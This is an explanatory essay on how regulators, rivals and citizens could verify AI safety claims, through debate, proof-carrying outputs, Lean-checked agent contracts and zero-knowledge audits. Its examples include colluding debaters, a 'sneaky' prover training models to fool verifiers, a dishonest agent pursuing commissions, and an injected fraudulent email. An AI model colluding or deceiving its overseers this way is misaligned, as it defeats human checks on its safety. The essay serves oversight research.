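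This result is still theoretical, and even experts needed time to get it right. According to the July 2026 revision, the main theorem in an earlier version contained an error caused by its definition of stability. Three of the six authors found and fixed it. A judge in such a debate would also have to understand why Alice's failure to challenge a probability is evidence against her, which is much less obvious than 15 being 3 × 5.

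### When both debaters belong to the same company

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using methods like debate to oversee its production systems. A company that did would most naturally use two copies of the same model as debaters, as these experiments did. A regulator or member of the public might then suspect that both debaters were working for the company.

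In the prime-counting example, the judge didn't have to trust Alice, but did have to trust Bob to look for her lie. If Bob were secretly on her side, he would dispute the range from 1 to 8, where her count was correct. Every check after that would succeed, and the judge would accept the false count of seven primes despite following the procedure correctly.

The limit on a reported pass therefore applies to a debate the company's side wins. Suppose a regulator learns that a human judge watched a debate and decided that a company's new system was safe. Let *r* be the regulator's probability that the debaters were really opposed. If they were, assume that the verdict is right 70 percent of the time, about the level that Rahman's judges reached, whether or not the system is safe. If they were colluding, the judge always decides that the system is safe. The likelihood ratio of the verdict is then

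(0.7*r* + 1 − *r*) / (0.3*r* + 1 − *r*)

| Regulator's probability that the debaters were opposed | Ratio if real debates are right 70 percent of the time | Ratio if real debates are always right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 2.3 | No limit |
| 90 percent | 2.0 | 10 |
| 50 percent | 1.3 | 2 |

Better debaters and wiser judges would do little to persuade a regulator who thought collusion was as likely as not. If that regulator initially thought the system was 20 percent likely to be safe, a verdict of "safe" would raise this to 25 percent when debates without collusion are right 70 percent of the time, and to only 33 percent when they are always right.

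A distrustful judge has more reason to rely on a debate that exposes an error than on one that finds none. Once Bob has led the judge to the claim that 15 is prime, the judge can see that it is false without trusting anyone. Colluding debaters could still stage a defeat by having Alice defend a true answer with a false step. But a company that wants its system approved has no obvious reason to do that, so a debate in which its own model exposes a flaw in its safety case deserves a lot of weight.

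The company can reasonably reply that two copies of a model do not collude just because they are identical. Programs that learned Go by playing against themselves became extremely strong because each copy was trained to beat the other, and debate likewise rewards each side for winning. If the company trained the debaters to win, Bob has a strong incentive to expose Alice. But outsiders would have to trust the company's account of the training or inspect the training records, which would then also need to be verified.

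They would also need to know how many debates the company had run. Suppose a real debate wrongly clears an unsafe system 5 percent of the time, and the company holds 20 independent debates and publishes only the most favorable one. An unsafe system would then have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one favorable verdict, so the likelihood ratio would fall from 20 to about 1.6, even though neither debater had cheated. The company could avoid this by announcing the number of debates in advance and publishing them all.

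Even if verdicts were honest, a debater could still influence the judge in other ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that there are usually many ways to win with true statements, so a debater can choose those that also give the judge some other impression its developer wants to create.

A stronger remedy is to let the people who distrust the company choose Bob. Bias is a problem in most kinds of checking, but debate needs a critic who is determined to find fault. If a critic supplied by a rival company or a campaign group attacked the safety case as hard as it could and the case survived, even a very suspicious regulator would have good reason to think the system more likely to be safe.

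How much a regulator's confidence should rise when an outside critic reports no fatal flaw depends on the critic's ability. If the critic would miss half of all fatal flaws, such a report is only twice as likely when there is no fatal flaw as when there is one. The ratio is the same for a perfect critic that the regulator thinks has a 50% chance of colluding with the company. The most capable critic may well be the company's own model. An outside critic would also need access to the code, test results and other evidence that the company might want to keep secret. Rival companies' models may have the same blind spots if they were trained on similar data, and the rivals might prefer not to expose a danger that their own products share. A regulator could use both kinds of critic, since the company's would be better at finding flaws and the outside critic would be more likely to report them.

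Carro, Liu and Rahman did not vary whom their judges believed the debaters worked for, so their study does not show how people would react to that information. Researchers could test this directly and at low cost by showing everyone the same debate about a product's safety, telling some that the manufacturer ran both sides and others that a consumer group ran the critic. If people respond as they did to election audits, what they are told about the critic should make a large difference. In the conversations about conspiracy theories, however, it made little difference whether people thought they were talking to a person or a machine.

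## Proofs delivered with AI outputs: who would have to believe them

A judge in an AI debate still has to follow part of an argument. Other researchers want AI systems to deliver each answer, program or planned action with a proof that a computer can check, so that nobody has to trust the system or follow its reasoning. The idea of proof-carrying outputs dates from the 1990s, when it worked well for narrow claims about small programs. People want to know much broader things about AI systems, such as whether a model is safe to release. Many of the people who would need convincing will also never run the checker themselves.

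### Running a stranger's program

Operating systems receive network data in small packets, and an application may want only a few of them. The fastest way to pick those out is to run the application's own filter program in the core of the operating system, where a faulty or malicious filter could read anything in memory. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out a solution in 1997:

1. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, which lists what a program may do and under what conditions.
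2. The supplier uses fixed rules to work out a logical statement from the program. If the statement is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The supplier proves the statement and sends the proof with the program.
4. The owner's computer works out the statement again from the program it received, and checks that the proof establishes it.
5. If the proof passes, the program runs at full speed with no further checks.

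Suppose the policy allows a filter to read positions 0 to *L* − 1 of a packet of length *L*, and promises that *L* is at least 64. For a filter that reads position 12, the supplier has to prove that

if *L* ≥ 64, then 0 ≤ 12 < *L*

which is easy. Another filter might read position *p*, where *p* is a number found in the packet itself. The supplier cannot prove that *p* is always less than *L*, because some packets will contain a larger number. Adding an instruction that tests *p* first makes the statement provable, and also makes the program safe.

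Necula preferred a proof to a trusted supplier's signature, since trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. If someone alters the program in transit, the proof will usually fail, and if it still passes, the altered program is safe too. Necula and Lee (1996) reported in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* that a filter's proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check and needed checking only once. The filters then ran about ten times faster than equivalent ones in a widely used system that checked memory accesses at run time.

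The owner still has to trust the checker and the policy. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) tried to minimize this trusted code and got it below 2,700 lines, compared with 50,000 to 200,000 in similar Java systems. About 800 of those lines did the checking. The other 1,865 stated what the proof had to establish, and more than half of them described what the instructions of one type of processor do. The researchers warned that an accurate checker is useless if it checks the wrong theorem.

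All those lines supported only the modest claim that a program never executes an illegal instruction or touches memory outside a given range, so a filter that discarded every packet would pass. The owner was also in an unusually strong position, having written the policy, chosen the checker and run it. The companies that bought into VIPER had done none of these things.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

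Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to provide guarantees of a similar kind. They argued that testing cannot be enough, because testers examined ChatGPT for months and users still found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Their proposal has three parts:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
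- **Specification:** a precise statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least puts a reliable limit on the chance that it does not.

The difficulty of such a proof depends on the claim. Proving that a made-to-order DNA machine will never make any sequence on a fixed list of pathogens requires almost no biology, but proving that it will never make anything harmful requires a model of how every possible sequence affects the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

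Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough models of the world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit," because the developer must now convince people that the world model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds would rather have researchers work out directly what could go wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and that people should be extremely skeptical of promises of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. A defender's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls these the two most substantive critiques of the proposal.

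Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification for *n* steps will meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)^*n*

With *ε* at one in a thousand, the guarantee is 90 percent for a plan of 100 steps but only 37 percent for one of 1,000 steps, even though the proof is perfect in both cases. Proponents of such guarantees argue that an AI system capable of carrying out a complicated, dangerous plan must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them.

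The last reply is the strongest. The argument from dangerous plans shows that a good model could exist, but an AI system's understanding of the world may not be in a form that people can read and check. And the formula helps only if someone can estimate *ε*, which is hardest in the unfamiliar situations that people worry about most.

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues described writing proofs as a very high burden, but the enormous Lean proofs of 2026 suggest that AI can take over much of that work. It is less clear how much AI has helped with the other two parts. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines, but Appel's group needed over 1,800 to specify memory safety on one processor. A model of how people would respond to an AI system's advice would be far longer, and a distrustful judge could dispute every line that affects the theorem's meaning.

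### Training a model to write solutions people can check

Also in 2024, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make an AI model's ordinary written solutions easier for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, they used grade-school math problems with known answers. When they rewarded a model only for getting the answer right, it improved at math, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds for each solution, became slower and less accurate at judging whether the solutions were correct.

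The researchers then trained two models against each other in rounds. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A much larger model, the prover, was instructed to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". It earned rewards in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The next round's verifier trained partly on these new solutions, so it learned to resist the tricks that had worked before.

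The verifiers became harder to fool. After the first round, no separately trained attacker could fool verifiers trained with a hundredth of the prover's computing power in the time it had. Attackers could fool verifiers trained with a thousandth of that power until the fifth round.

Contractors also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the model's solutions before training, and more of them were correct. But the model still solved fewer problems than the one rewarded only for correct answers, a shortfall the researchers call a "legibility tax." Contractors also caught fewer of the sneaky prover's mistakes in later rounds, though this result came from a pilot study whose design the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

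These results are encouraging for a judge who trusts whoever gave the model its instructions. But the helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different instructions, so a suspicious judge cannot tell from the style of a clear, convincing solution which instructions produced it. The method also needed problems with known answers, at least for training, and human overseers often won't have those.

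Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a model could avoid the legibility tax by keeping its reasoning separate from its proof of correctness. Two proposals from 2026 similarly let the AI system reason in any way and have a computer check only its output.

### Proofs for an AI agent's actions

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies Necula's idea to AI agents that spend money and handle documents for people. In its main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. Under the contract, the agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels that an agreed AI model has rated at least 7 out of 10.

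The agent works inside a sealed program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee. Before each action, the Airlock generates a statement of what must be true for the action to comply with the contract, and the agent must supply a Lean proof of that statement. The agent cannot substitute an easier theorem, because the Airlock generates the statement.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a dishonest agent that tries to book a hotel because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The agreed model has not yet rated the hotel, so no valid proof exists and the booking does not go through. When the agent asks for a rating, the model gives the hotel only 5, and it gives the same rating when asked again. Later the agent reads a fraudulent email with instructions to send the passport to a strange address. The Airlock blocks that too, without having to detect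 the fraud. When the agent can prove that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock pays the fee, and the family cannot withhold it.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds whatever the agent does, as long as their assumptions about everything around the agent are true. The family has to trust the proof checker, the Airlock and the descriptions of what each tool does. For example, the budget limit may fail if the payment company accepts instructions from outside the Airlock. Before signing, the parties would list each of these assumptions, the evidence for it and who is responsible if it is false. If the ministry had given VIPER's customers a list like this, they would have known which links in the proof were missing.

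The contract can also be wrong. It might require a flight and a hotel without requiring that their dates match. Every action could then pass, and the family would still end up with a useless trip. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest having AI systems search for such absurd but permitted outcomes before anyone signs. They have not yet tested how well this works or whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough.

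Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested a related system in which Lean checks the rules surrounding a language model. In one test, an AI agent worked with files in a sandbox, and Koomullil inserted unsafe actions for the system to catch.

| Protection | Unsafe actions blocked |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| List of forbidden commands | 28% |
| Lean-checked rules | 67% |

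The Lean-checked rules did not block any of the legitimate deletions and similar actions in the test. But they fell well short of Koomullil's target of blocking 95 percent of dangerous actions, because they did not cover every danger. If a safe action always passes and an unsafe one passes 33 percent of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of only about 3 in favor of safety, even for a judge who is certain that Lean and everyone involved are reliable. Koomullil could at least identify the missing rules from the system's logs.

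A second test covered answers that contradicted the documents they relied on. The system caught all the contradictions Koomullil had inserted while blocking 6.4 percent of sound answers, whereas a simpler method had to block 26.6 percent of sound answers to catch them all. The result is somewhat less impressive than it looks because Koomullil had revised the hypotheses over several versions of the test. The system also relies on another AI model to classify whether a document contradicts a claim, so Lean confirms only that the system correctly applied its rules to that model's output. An answer that agrees with false documents will be wrong but still get a valid certificate.

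The third kind of certificate concerns how a search system converts text into numbers. It is useful only if changing the meaning of a text shifts those numbers more than harmless rewording does. This was true for 98 to 100 percent of long paragraphs but only 20 to 30 percent of short, deliberately difficult questions. Users would therefore learn little from a valid proof until they knew which kind of text they had.

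In about 13 percent of the OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's theorem. Contracts and safety rules are probably harder to state formally than theorems, because mathematicians start from precise definitions.

Koomullil counted blocked actions and errors, and Kirchner's group measured how accurately people judged solutions. Neither tested whether people trusted an AI system more after learning that a computer had checked a proof.

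### Auditing a model without seeing it

A company may refuse to show its model to an auditor because the model is valuable or contains private data. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs for such cases. In its example, a bank has to show an auditor that its credit scores come from an approved model.

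First the bank commits to the model by giving the auditor a hash of it. The hash reveals nothing useful about the model but would change if the bank altered a single number in it. The bank does the same for a list of approved inputs, using a type of hash that later lets it prove an item is on the list without revealing the item. It then rewrites the model's calculation as a long series of additions, multiplications and table lookups. For each score under audit, it proves a statement of this form:

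"I know a model with this hash, and an input on the approved list, that together produce this score."

The auditor sees the two hashes, the score, the proof and a key for checking it. The model's internal numbers and the applicant's data stay hidden.

The method is practical for small models. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested it on a network with 7,800 internal numbers, trained on credit data. A proof took about 0.7 seconds to make and 0.15 seconds to check. That is fast enough for an occasional audit, but making the proof took about 100,000 times as long as running the model. A network with 3.5 million internal numbers took about 8 seconds per proof.

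Scaramuzza and colleagues write that such auditing "doesn't completely eliminate the need for trust, but it relocates it." The auditor no longer has to believe the bank but, they say, has to trust the cryptography and the link between the hashes and the things they stand for. Their list of assumptions also includes the software that makes the proofs and the computer it runs on.

The proof also covers a rounded version of the model, because the cryptography works with whole numbers. The rounding can change a score by up to about one part in a thousand. If the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.65, an applicant whose true score is 0.6497 could get a loan because of the rounding.

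A more serious gap is that the bank could prove things about the approved model while using a different one for its customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues compare the general danger to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software behaved differently during emissions tests. Their system does not close this gap, and they recommend adding separate evidence about which model is running, for example from special hardware.

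The proof also cannot show that the approved inputs are true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Cryptography can show that the report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining. Similarly, a proof about a credit score does not show that the applicant's recorded income is correct, or that the approved model is fair.

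### One proof and four judges

Suppose such proofs have become affordable for large models. An AI company announces that its new model refused at least 990 of 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, as graded by a fixed computer program. It publishes a hash of the model and a zero-knowledge proof of the result. An engineer at the company, a regulator, a rival government and a skeptical citizen all receive the same proof.

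The judges all want to know whether the model that customers use would refuse nearly all such requests. Suppose each starts out 20 percent sure that it would, and that the test never passes a bad model if the whole checking chain is sound. The trust levels in the table are invented, and represent how much each judge would trust the chain if the claim were false.

| Judge | Trust in the chain | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief after the pass |
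|---|---|---|---|
| Company engineer | 95% | 20 | 83% |
| Regulator | 80% | 5 | 56% |
| Rival government | 20% | 1.25 | 24% |
| Citizen | 50% | 2 | 33% |

Stronger cryptography would barely change these figures unless a judge doubted the cryptography itself. The easiest useful improvement differs for each of the four.

**The engineer** has little use for the proof, because anyone with access to the model can rerun the test, which takes far less computation than proving the result. The engineer's remaining doubts are about the test. The questions may have leaked into the training data, so that the model learned to refuse those requests and not others like them. The grading program may also count a reply as a refusal because it begins with an apology, even if it goes on to explain the attack. The easiest remedy is to have colleagues who did not train the model write new questions and read a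 sample of the graded answers.

**The regulator** shares those doubts and has others, because the company wants approval. The company may have tested twenty versions of the model and published the best result, or it may give customers a different model from the one it tested. Following a fixed order would solve much of this with almost no extra work. The regulator and the company first agree on the specification, including the grading program and the pass mark. The company then publishes the hash of its final model, and the regulator reveals the questions only after that. By then the company can no longer train on the questions or choose a version that happens to do well on them. It would also have to register every attempt, so that it could not keep submitting new models until one passed.

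The regulator could find out what customers are getting by asking questions through ordinary accounts and later demanding proof that the committed model gave the answers. The company would need to keep records of any random choices the model made, but it would not know in advance which answers it would have to prove. If the company secretly used another model for 10 percent of answers, and the two models always answered differently, 44 checks would have a 99 percent chance of catching it. If these measures raised the regulator's trust in the chain from 80 to 95 percent, the same proof would raise the regulator's belief to 83 percent instead of 56.

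**The rival government** suspects the regulator as well as the company, so the regulator's approval adds little. It also has reason to worry about the cryptography. The proof system in the bank example depends on numbers from a one-time setup, and the participants in that setup could forge proofs if they secretly kept data they were supposed to destroy. Other systems take these numbers from public sources of randomness, but their proofs are larger and slower to check. The easiest change is therefore to use one of those systems and let the rival's cryptographers write their own checker, much as mathematicians ran several independent kernels on Lean proofs. The rival should also contribute some of the questions.

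Dalrymple and colleagues argue that proof certificates could help such parties cooperate with minimal trust, much as verification helped make nuclear treaties possible. The comparison works for the declared model, but a treaty partner may most fear a second, undeclared one, and a proof about one file cannot show that no other exists. Ruling that out would take inspections of data centers or something similar, which would be expensive and hard to agree on. A rival that mainly fears a hidden model will believe the company's claim more after using its own checker, but it won't feel much safer.

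The citizen can download the checker and watch it report a pass, but cannot tell whether the program is trustworthy or what the pass implies, and so has to decide which people to believe. The easiest change is to give a role to an organization that the citizen already trusts, preferably one that has criticized the company. It would run its own checker, write some of the questions and publish the result whatever it was. The company and the organization should also agree beforehand on what would count as a failure. Otherwise the organization could confirm the result while raising new complaints, as Cyber Ninjas did in Arizona.

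The announcement's wording matters too. Critics can test the claim "refused at least 990 of 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks" with requests of their own, whereas "mathematically proven safe" is open to the kind of dispute that VIPER's customers had with the ministry. Even with the accurate wording, citizens may lose confidence when they hear that the company asked its model only 1,000 questions, as many of Dalela's participants did when they learned how few ballots an audit would check. The citizens would have better reason than those participants, because the company did not draw its questions at random from everything that attackers might ask.
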